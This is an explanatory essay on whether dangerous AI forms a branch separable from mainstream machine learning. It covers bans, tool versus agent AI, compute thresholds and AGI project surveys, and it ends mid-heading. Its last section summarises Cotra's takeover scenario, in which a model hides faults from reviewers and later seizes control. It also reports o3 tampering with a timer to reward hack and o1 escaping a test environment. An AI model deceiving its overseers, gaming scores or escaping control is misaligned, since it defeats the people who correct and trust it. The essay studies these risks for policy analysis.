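# Can dangerous AI be restricted separately from mainstream machine learning?

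## The question, and what a separate branch would mean

Machine learning is the field of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following steps that a programmer wrote out. It produced the chatbots, image generators and coding assistants that spread after 2022. Their makers mostly train a very large neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), on a great deal of text and other data, and they aim for one model that can do many kinds of task. The *mainstream path* is the set of methods and goals that most machine-learning research and commercial AI development follow at a given time.

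Some researchers and politicians fear that AI will contribute to a catastrophe, and want governments to forbid the kind of AI that could. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a law in the US. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, though proposed laws define it differently. How much society would lose under such a law depends on whether the feared AI would come from continuing mainstream machine learning or from a separate branch of the field. Even people who agree about the danger dispute this factual question.

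### The two answers

On the first answer, dangerous AI is the next stage of ordinary development. Each generation of models has more *general capability*, meaning better performance across many kinds of task, and the dangerous abilities improve along with the rest. If so, stopping dangerous AI would require stopping mainstream machine learning at some point, and losing whatever later models would have done for medicine, software or science. A halt might still be worth it, but its supporters would have to show that the danger outweighs that loss, and they could not promise that ordinary progress would continue. A researcher who improves everyday models would also be adding to the danger, whatever she intends.

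On the second answer, dangerous AI is a *separable branch*, a line of work that could stop with little loss to the rest. The physicist Anthony Aguirre holds a version of this view. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a longer essay, he argues against building superintelligence and uncontrollable general AI, but says to "build many other forms of AI". If he is right, a ban would protect against the danger with little loss to other research, and the researcher can avoid contributing to the danger by choosing what she works on.

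Some proposals fall between these two answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The treaty would stop general models from becoming more capable, keep existing models in use, and exempt AI for particular applications, such as self-driving cars. Its drafters hope that the limits on research would do negligible damage outside AI, but concede that the limits would have to be somewhat broad within it. Their position largely agrees with the first answer, because they treat further progress in general-purpose models as the same thing as the danger and expect to save the narrower work.

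### Three families of dangerous capability

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company, which makes ChatGPT, handles such abilities. It covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI was rewriting the document by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so its thresholds may change. The 2025 text is still useful because it describes each danger alongside the benefit that comes from the same ability.

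The first family is biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical", the level above, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The benefit of these capabilities is faster discovery, including of cures.

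The second family is cyberattack. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without human help, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. Defenders need much the same skill to find and repair those flaws.

The third danger is loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 independent experts contributed, uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The 2025 framework addresses this danger indirectly by tracking AI that speeds up AI research, since progress could then outpace the people overseeing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, lists loss of control by name.

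The answer may differ between these families. Help with a biological weapon depends in part on specialist knowledge, which a developer might hope to keep out of a model. Dangerous software skills are harder to separate, because a model that writes working code can also help to write malicious code. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, an August 2026 notice about its then-unreleased model Astra, reported significant advances in both programming and cybersecurity, and said that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level. This is what we would expect if the first answer were right, but it is weak evidence, because improvement in both doesn't show whether OpenAI could have had the programming without the hacking. Loss of control has no subject matter of its own, and would draw on planning, persistence and skill with computers, all of which customers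 want.

### How developers make a model, and what a restriction could act on

Before any particular model exists, researchers look for better ways to train networks, and either publish what they find or keep it secret. A restriction at this stage would forbid some lines of research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) catalogues possible controls, including a ban on specified research into better algorithms, with oversight meant to let beneficial work continue. Barnett and colleagues judge that such a ban would take significant effort to implement.

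Developers then collect and clean the training data, a huge number of examples from across the internet. They can leave out certain material so that the model never learns it, which is called *data filtering*.

The next step is *pretraining*, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict this data. In doing so, it picks up facts, languages and skills that nobody selected individually. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. That much hardware is hard to hide, so many proposals would forbid training runs that exceed a set number of computing operations, or require permission for them.

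The result is a base model, which developers refine. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as X-ray images. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, for instance whether a mathematical answer is correct. A restriction could forbid training on particular tasks, such as breaking into networks. It could also require *unlearning*, which changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge.

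Before release, developers connect the model to web search, memory, filters that block harmful requests, and "scaffolding" that lets the model plan and act over many steps. The same weights can therefore answer questions in a chat window or run a long project on a computer, depending on the software around them.

A developer can release a model in two main ways. If it publishes the weights, the model becomes an *open-weight model*, which anyone can run or retrain. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and users can remove the model's safeguards more easily, so any restriction has to be in place before publication. If the developer keeps the weights, it can sort users into *access tiers*, levels of permission to use different abilities. A vetted vaccine laboratory might then get answers that the public does not. This interferes little with mainstream machine learning, but the model still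 has the dangerous ability, and a thief who copied the weights would have it too.

Timing matters because, as Barnett and colleagues point out, limits on training become less relevant once someone has trained a dangerous system, and governments then have to control its use.

### Five places where a branch might divide from the rest

**Autonomy.** A rule could ban *agents*, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions, while permitting *tool AI*, which answers or analyses on request and takes no other action. People would lose little under this rule if they mostly want advice and analysis from AI, but a lot if they mainly want it to do the work for them. The rule would also be hard to enforce at the level of the model, because a customer may be able to turn a tool into an agent by adding scaffolding.

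Dangerous AI might come from large neural networks like today's, or from some other design that nobody has yet made to work. A government could restrict research on another design and leave mainstream machine learning alone, but large neural networks are the mainstream. The restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose start with current methods and could extend to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

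One way to draw the line is by subject knowledge, so that the model stays general and lacks only certain topics, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Data filtering, unlearning and access tiers are all attempts to do this. Biology looks like the best candidate, and loss of control looks like the worst because there is no distinct body of knowledge about it to leave out.

**The use of AI in AI research.** In *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), each generation of AI systems helps build a better one. A rule could prohibit this use of AI and allow all others. One of the "Critical" markers in OpenAI's 2025 framework is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model reaches the lower "High" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. Many software companies would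 pay for such an assistant, so a rule set at that level would need a way to distinguish AI research from other programming.

**Scale of computing power.** The draft treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill starts at 10^25, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Scale is easier to define than the other four, but it is also the crudest, because you can't tell what a model learned from the number of operations used to train it. By this definition, dangerous AI is a separate branch only if smaller models are enough for ordinary uses.

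Someone can consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. For example, they might think that filtering would keep weapons biology out of a model with little downside, but that no restriction could do the same for hacking.

The answer can also change as mainstream machine learning changes. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining. By the end of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of the gains were coming from later training and from extra computing at the time of use, and agents were becoming more common across industries. A ban on training models to act over many steps would have held developers back much less before that shift than after it.

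Thresholds on computing power also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, which is below the treaty's threshold for monitoring. Progress can also be sudden. According to the same line of research, the transformer, the network design behind most current models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, equal to nearly two years of average progress, at once. This is why the drafters want to restrict research as well as hardware.

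### Measuring what a restriction costs

*Collateral loss* is the useful ability or research that a restriction removes along with a dangerous capability. Measuring it takes care because test scores in different subjects do not share a scale. Losing ten points on a chemistry exam may be a bigger setback than losing twenty on a law exam.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measure the effect of filtering by converting a model's loss, its error in predicting text, into computing power. They trained ordinary models of several sizes and recorded how well each predicted text on a given subject. They then worked out how much computing power an ordinary model would need to match a model trained on filtered data. If it needs only a thousandth of the computing power used to train the filtered model, filtering has cut the effective computing power on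 that subject to 1/1000. They made this comparison for medicine, which they chose to remove as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and separately checked the effect on subjects they wanted to keep, including biology.

Suppose a developer spends 10^25 operations on a model and tries two restrictions. All the figures that follow are invented.

| Invented restriction | Dangerous skill, set back to | Neighbouring useful skill, set back to |
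|---|---|---|
| A data filter | 1/1000 | 1/2 |
| A cap on training | 1/10 | 1/10 |

With the filter, the model is as good at the dangerous skill as an ordinary model that took 10^22 operations, and as good at the useful skill as one that took 5 × 10^24. With the cap, it performs at the 10^24 level on both. If the threefold yearly trend holds for single skills as well as for whole models, the filter sets the useful skill back by roughly seven and a half months and the dangerous skill by more than six years. The cap sets both back by about two years.

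Only the filter shows a separable branch. The cap has the same effect as training a smaller model with a tenth of the computing power, which moves both skills back together along the mainstream path. If the developer later uses ten times as much computing power under the same restriction, both skills return to their original levels. With the filter, a tenfold increase takes the useful skill well past its original level while the dangerous one is still at 1/100, provided the filter works equally well on the larger model.

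The evidence for a branch is the gap between the two setbacks. That gap is 500-fold for the filter, and there is no gap for the cap. A large cut to the dangerous skill is not enough to show a branch, since a restriction that set both skills back to 1/1000 would be more drastic than the filter or the cap but would leave no gap between them.

The gap does not show whether the model is safe. If the developer began with enough computing power, a thousandth of it might still make the model dangerous. The gap also depends on the choice of neighbouring skill. Testing the model on French poetry will make a filter on weapons chemistry seem almost harmless to other skills, while testing it on industrial chemistry will reveal more damage. Some useful work also needs the forbidden knowledge itself. A scientist who designs vaccines against a dangerous virus may have to know what makes it dangerous, so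 the loss that matters to her is the reduction to 1/1000.

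## Arguments that useful AI can, or cannot, do without autonomy

Writers on AI risk were arguing about how much tool AI could do a decade before there were general-purpose models to test. The dispute took its present form in a 2012 article about where to donate money.

### Karnofsky's tools and Yudkowsky's reply

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute to donors. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected an advanced AI to pursue some goal with overwhelming skill, and wanted to work out beforehand how to make that goal good. Karnofsky thought this plan would almost certainly fail and that the institute had neglected a safer option.

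Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs with the same first step, which is to calculate the action that would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one for the driver to follow, adjust or ignore. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky believed they could do this with nearly all existing software, and he expected the same of general AI. He also saw no reason to expect such a system to deceive anyone, since its program contains no instruction to get its suggestions accepted.

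Karnofsky anticipated several objections. One was that AI would become an agent by improving itself. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. Another was that gathering data is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool could recommend what data to collect and leave the collecting to people. He did not deny that a team racing for power might build an agent anyway, but he thought security measures should stop such teams. So even on his view, a ban would need enforcement, however good the tools were.

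Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied the same year. He accepted that tool AI might turn out to be the right choice, but argued that "show the user a plan" is much harder to specify than it sounds. No planner can examine every possible action, so a system for hard problems has to search selectively and may have to do original research. The user may then be unable to check the answer. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of positions, and a biologist who receives a DNA sequence for a supposed cancer cure can't tell from reading it whether the protein will work. If the system is also required to make its plans understandable, it must choose explanations for their effect on a person. If it scores those explanations by the outcomes they lead to, it may prefer a false one that gets the user to do what its criteria favour.

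Yudkowsky also disputed that most software gives advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval. He argued that we notice advisory programs because they are the ones we interact with, and that engineers leave out human approval wherever its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

Later events support part of each position. The chatbots that spread after 2022 were general and mostly answered questions, so Karnofsky was right that general ability could arrive as a tool. But a language model has no list of scored actions that a programmer could display instead of executing. A developer can keep the model from acting only by leaving out the scaffolding for taking actions, which customers can often add themselves. In 2025 the companies began supplying it. In January OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser on the user's behalf, and in February Anthropic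 released Claude Code, which writes and runs software on a programmer's machine.

### Why tools might turn into agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are worth more to users, and that a system which chooses its own actions learns and computes better. If only the first claim is true, people would spend more time and labour under a ban on agents but would still get equally good advice. If the second is also true, the advice would get worse too.

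The claim about value starts from what people want. A driver, for example, wants to be at her destination, and directions are only a substitute. Gwern then applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. In an invented example, an AI spends nine hours on a job and a person spends one hour checking its work. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes ten times faster and the check still takes an hour, the job takes 1.9 hours, and removing the person saves more than half. The pressure to drop human approval therefore grows as AI improves.

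The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves, but later chose among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool AI may add to the pressure for autonomy by recommending that its owner let it act as an agent. The best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of everything the owner controls, including the AI, so it may involve letting the AI carry out the plan. A ban could survive this because the owner still has to agree, but she would have to reject the plan her AI had ranked first.

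The commercial shift to agents in 2025 and 2026 is what we would expect if Gwern were right about their value. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says companies build agents because their users want them. Users evidently put up with some strange behaviour. In an example from *45 Thoughts About Agents*, an agent was told that one element of a website looked wrong when the user's phone was in dark mode, and it tried to stop the whole page from entering dark mode. The same piece nevertheless reports that agents reach the right result on a growing range of tasks, partly because they keep trying. Sales don't show how large the benefit is, because customers will buy an agent whether it saves them ten minutes a day or replaces a whole department.

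Gwern supports the claim about learning with a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so its options include all of the tool's, and its best possible result is at least as good. The agent will therefore do at least as well as the tool, as long as it has enough data to learn when acting is useless and plans far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the agent does any better than the tool, because the two could do equally well.

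As evidence of a gap, he cites cases in which a system does better when it can make choices. For example, a system might have to find the point on a line where examples switch from one label to another. It needs on the order of 1/ε random examples to bring its error down to ε. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only about log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that means roughly ten examples instead of roughly a thousand. A more realistic case is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

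Gwern counts it as an action when a network selects which part of a sentence to focus on, how long to compute, or which training example to study next. Most of these choices have little to do with the autonomy that people fear. A ban on agents could permit all of them, and could also permit AlphaGo's practice games, since the moves affected only a simulated board. On this reading, a ban would make tools less intelligent only if it forbade this kind of practice during training.

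That distinction is harder to maintain when a model practices on a working computer. A model that learns by running programs, reading the error messages and trying again is acquiring the skills of an agent, even if its developer plans to sell it as a tool. OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025, shows how a product can combine the two. The customer asks a question and receives a written report, as with a tool, but the model decides over many steps what to search for and what to read. Forbidding those steps would make the answers worse, as Gwern predicted.

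He admits that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train, and calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. The computer scientist Boaz Barak took this point further in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). A forklift lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter, but it has no plans of its own. Barak suggested that language models could similarly supply intelligence to whichever person or program was using them. He noted that the great majority of the computing power used to train them went into pretraining, and only a little into later refinement. That description fits 2023 better than 2026, because the training after pretraining now matters more.

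If Barak was right, a developer could leave out autonomy and lose very little intelligence, but anyone who had the model could add the autonomy back just as easily. Barak expected people to do this, and thought the likely result was many agents with competing aims rather than a single dominant one. *LLMs as a planning overhang* objects that if agents were restricted and tools promoted, every improvement in the tools would make the eventual agents more powerful from their first day. It even considers the reverse policy of speeding up agents and slowing down tools, so that influential agents arrive while the planning software they can draw on is still weak.

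### Many services instead of one agent

Karnofsky imagined one very capable tool, but Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that general ability does not have to reside in a single system. Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He pictured a large collection of AI services, each using limited resources to do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. No one service can do everything, but one kind of service develops new services, so the collection can expand to meet any demand.

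Drexler used translation as an example of a service that could know an enormous amount and still be safe. A translator benefits from knowing psychology, history and chemistry, but its task ends once it has turned one text into another. He accepted systems that act, and counted self-driving cars among the services, but he objected to open-ended agents, which pursue goals in the world at large and modify themselves to do so better. A ban on such agents would sacrifice much less than a ban on everything that takes actions, because people could still hand over whole jobs as long as the jobs had limits.

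Drexler also answered the claim that competition will remove humans from decision-making. He granted that speed would put AI in charge of missile guidance and financial trading. But he argued that strategy is different because quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader in a hurry could pick one from a short list in moments. He also argued that leaders like to keep their authority.

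Drexler conceded, however, that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services that can build anything can build a general agent. He thought that someone probably would build one unless actively prevented. He called such an agent "a potential branch" from the path of automated research, which makes his view a version of the separable-branch answer, but by his account the branch becomes easier to reach as the permitted services improve.

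*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several discussions with Drexler, sets out the main objections to his model. It argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks also don't divide neatly. Someone writing about a complicated idea relies on an overall impression of it, which changes as she writes, so it's hard to see how one service could understand the idea while another wrote the essay. Engineers can build systems out of parts, but parts that humans design and understand tend to do worse than parts that emerge from training the whole system together.

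Separate services would also need many of the same mental faculties, so it would be cheaper to build those once. The services would need a coordinator too, and for large projects it would need a broad understanding of the world and long-term plans, which would make it much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. The critic also doubted that humans would stay in charge, since a company gains nothing by paying a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice. Still, he expected AI services to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, and he thought Drexler's version of superintelligence was less likely to end in catastrophe.

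The critic has turned out to be right about shared faculties. Companies now sell one model that translates, writes code and answers legal questions. But they deploy it much as Drexler described. Each session ends when the customer's task is done, so the same network can do thousands of jobs at once without pursuing a common goal across them. The limits now come from the size of the job rather than the design of the model, which makes them easy to extend. An agent that fixes a fault in a program and stops is clearly a service in Drexler's sense, but an agent told to run a business for a year is much less clearly one.

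### Planning and awareness as by-products

In his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was concerned about systems that combine three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans towards objectives, based on a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model represents reasonably accurately what the system would gain from power over people and its surroundings. Aguirre is similarly concerned about the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In principle, then, a developer could leave out planning or awareness and keep the capability.

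Carlsmith doubted that developers would do without planning and awareness in AI systems, for three reasons. First, these abilities are useful, since many valuable jobs involve pursuing an objective in a world full of other people. Second, training one general planner and applying it to a job might take less effort than building a set of narrow systems, even if the narrow systems could do the job. Third, the abilities may appear without anyone aiming for them. Training may produce planning if planning helps a system do well in training. A model trained on enough text to advise a company on a takeover has also learned how people acquire and lose power, and keeping that out would take extra work. Carlsmith put the chance of strong incentives to build such systems at 80 per cent, assuming they become possible and affordable. That number is a personal judgement, but the direction of the market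 since then is consistent with it.

There is some evidence for the by-product argument. Gwern had regarded it as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text. Imitating a character with goals is not the same as having goals, but a user can still turn the imitation into an agent by connecting the model's output to a computer. *Aren't AIs just tools?* goes further and claims that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to have a human solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. These incidents are good evidence that capable models find methods nobody suggested to them. But people had already given both models a task and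 some means of acting, so the incidents are poor evidence that a system with neither would become an agent by itself.

### A predictor built to have no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's neural networks, wants a different kind of training because of the by-product problem. He and his colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They call the system Scientist AI because it is meant to explain the world rather than act in it. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

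An ordinary language model learns to imitate text, much of which comes from people with aims of their own, and later training rewards it for pleasing users or finishing tasks. Bengio expects both stages to instil goals. Scientist AI would instead treat text as evidence that needs explaining. If a web page states that a drug is safe, the system learns for certain only that someone wrote so, which the truth might explain and a wish to sell the drug might explain as well. One part of the system, the world model, produces theories that could account for the data. The other part, the inference machine, uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. In the ideal case, the answer is an average over all the theories, with each one weighted by how well the evidence supports it:

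P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

When well-supported theories disagree, the probability is near the middle, so the system reports uncertainty instead of a confident answer. Nobody can calculate this probability for theories of the whole world, so a neural network would have to learn to approximate it.

The argument that the system has no goals rests on what it is trained to estimate. Given the data, each question has one correct probability, which does not depend on what anyone does after hearing it. A network that shaded its answers to influence the reader would be less accurate, and training would correct this. This addresses Yudkowsky's worry that a system might select explanations for their effect. But the argument applies fully only to the ideal calculation. A real network will contain errors, and it is an open question whether those could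 include something that behaves like a goal. Bengio and his colleagues expect more computing power to reduce the errors.

Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve some aim, carries out that action and reports the result back to it. Bengio and his colleagues recognise this possibility. Such an agent would still differ from the ones they fear most, because its aim would be written in the program, where anyone could read it, whereas a goal that a network picks up in training may stay hidden. Their design therefore offers more protection against an AI that develops its own goals than against a person with harmful ones.

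They also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail. When another company's agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it would do serious harm, and the software blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. This suits the 2026 market far better than a ban because companies could keep selling agents. The threshold would have to be very low, though. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 9.5 per cent. The guardrail also still relies on agents to act, so it can't be used to show whether we could do without them.

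### How much a ban on autonomy would cost

Theory can show that useful tools are possible and that companies have an incentive to go beyond them, but not how much we would lose by stopping at tools, because that depends on the work. In drug research, an AI may propose a molecule in an hour, but laboratories and clinics then need years to test it. Requiring a scientist to approve each proposal would hardly slow the research, and Drexler points out that law and ethics already require human oversight in parts of this work.

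Programming is at the other extreme. Suppose an agent fixes a fault in 200 steps of five seconds each, or about 17 minutes. If a programmer takes 30 seconds to approve each step, her approvals add 100 minutes, and she might as well do much of the work herself. If she approves only the plan at the start and the result at the end, taking ten minutes for each, she adds 20 minutes. But between the approvals the agent chooses its own actions towards a goal, and anyone drafting a ban on agents would have to decide whether to allow that.

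## Whether the danger comes from today's methods or a different design

Tool AI and agents differ in what they do, but people also disagree about how engineers would have to build dangerous AI. Many people who worried about AI in the 2010s assumed that dangerous AI would come from a separate line of research, because the researchers openly trying to build general AI formed their own small group.

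### General AI as a small discipline

The group called its goal *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. The group had a society, a journal and a yearly conference. Most other researchers worked on narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, based a policy on the division between narrow AI and AGI. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, argued that AGI research is unethical. He reasoned that a true AGI could solve any problem and improve itself, so it could outcompete people at everything and put them at risk of extinction. It might also be conscious, in which case experiments on it could cause suffering. He saw neither problem in work on sorting mail or checking spelling. He therefore proposed review boards, like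 those that vet medical research, in which AI experts would decide whether each proposal concerned a limited domain or might lead to AGI. In the second case, the researchers could lose their funding or face a partial or complete ban, with a possible exception for work on safety. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, kept the boards but objected only to AGI research "without careful safety design in advance", and added supervision as a milder option.

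This restriction would have had few drawbacks if the boards could have recognised the dangerous proposals. But a board applying Yampolskiy's test would probably have approved two projects that contributed to today's general models, because each was about a single task. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, an early success for the methods behind those models. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer as a better way to translate between languages. People now use general chatbots built on this work for tasks as narrow as checking spelling.

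No one had worked out how the boards would operate, either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) criticized the many calls for such boards, including Yampolskiy and Fox's, for not addressing the practical task of designing one.

### Counting the AGI projects

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum, who runs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, tried to list every active AGI project. He searched earlier technical surveys, the AGI journal and conference papers, and the web. He then recorded each project's location, size and stated goals, and whether it published its code, had military connections, or worked on safety.

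Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They also revised the 2017 figures, because the new searches found many projects that the first survey had missed.

| | 2017, first count | 2017, revised | 2020 |
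|---|---|---|---|
| Active projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Projects in private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Projects in universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Small projects (about 5 staff or fewer) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Large projects (about 50 staff or more) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Regulation looked manageable because most of the projects, including most of the larger ones, were in the US or allied countries, so a few governments could have covered nearly all the work. Baum saw an important role for review boards because so many projects were in universities. By 2020 companies had more of the projects, and Fitzgerald and colleagues thought corporate governance was the urgent issue. They suggested that policymakers might concentrate on the largest projects. Open code was harder to deal with, since 33 of the 72 projects had put some online, where anyone could build on it.

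However, these counts depended on what the projects said about themselves. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) unless a group said it was trying to build AGI. They said there was too much deep learning to survey project by project, and that it would have dominated the results. They classed Google Brain, which had helped to invent the transformer, as mainly narrow AI. They also looked carefully at seven large technology companies, including Amazon and Alibaba, and found no AGI projects. Within five years, Amazon had opened an AGI lab and Alibaba's chief executive had named AGI as the company's main goal. The survey also found 39 projects that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it, so a regulator who relied on declared aims would have investigated those projects and ignored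 Google Brain.

The list did include OpenAI and DeepMind, which later built some of the leading general models. Their stated aim differed from that of other researchers, but they pursued it with the same kind of neural networks that others used to label photographs and translate text.

### General AI without a new idea

Paul Christiano, later a researcher at OpenAI, had described this possibility in *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016). He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. In his scenario, a large neural network might reproduce the quick judgements people make without deliberating. Engineers could connect it to simple components, such as a memory, to help it work through longer problems. Some form of reinforcement learning, perhaps combined with imitation of people, might then train the whole system to think as well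 as a human. Christiano considered this plausible but did not predict it. He thought safety researchers should prioritize it because they could start work immediately, using methods they already had.

Jessica Taylor's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* introduced a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that assumed future AI would still rely heavily on something like deep learning, though she said she was not confident of this. A footnote gave another reason to do the work. Even if AGI turned out mostly unlike current machine learning, the parts that resembled it were easier to study. The institute's older research programme made no assumption about the design.

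Christiano's essay showed how familiar methods might produce a very capable system, but not why it would be dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave an argument for the danger in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagined a company that trains one large network, called Alex, to do a remote employee's computer work. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people doing their jobs. Finally, it practises a huge variety of tasks by reinforcement learning, scored by human reviewers and automatic checks.

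Cotra expected this training to make Alex good at planning and at understanding its own situation, including who scores its work and what they can see. The reviewers will sometimes make mistakes. If Alex writes a faulty program, for example, it may score higher by hiding the fault well than by reporting it. Over many such cases, training reinforces whatever earns the best score, which is usually good work but occasionally deception. When the reviewers catch a deception they mark it down, but Alex may learn from this either to be honest or to be more careful not to get caught.

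While Alex is in the laboratory, cooperating serves it best, whatever goals it has developed, so its behaviour looks reassuring. The company then puts many copies to work on research, including research into better AI, and they move too fast for people to follow. Cooperation may then no longer be their best option, because they could take control of the computers that record their scores, or of anything else that serves their goals, and stop people from taking it back.

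This conclusion assumes that the company is racing to build the most powerful AI it can, that this training method is enough to produce AI that transforms science, and that the company makes only basic safety efforts, such as penalising the bad behaviour it notices. Cotra did not claim that takeover was unavoidable.

There is good evidence that models exploit faulty scoring. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case it tampered with the timer that measured how fast its program ran. But a model can learn to cheat on tests without forming any plan that extends beyond them, and it may also learn and keep some honesty from human examples. The step from dishonest shortcuts to a coordinated takeover is the weakest part of Cotra's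 argument. It is hard to test safely because, if the argument is right, models will behave well until they have an opportunity to take over.

If she is right, a law could not single out an unusual new training method, because companies use every stage of Alex's training to make ordinary products. A government might permit prediction and imitation but forbid reinforcement learning across a wide range of long tasks. That rule would have allowed most of what made the chatbots of 2023 useful, but it would forbid much of the training behind the agents that companies sell now. Requiring countermeasures, such as better checks on the scoring, would rule out less useful training, if the countermeasures worked.

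### The case for a missing idea

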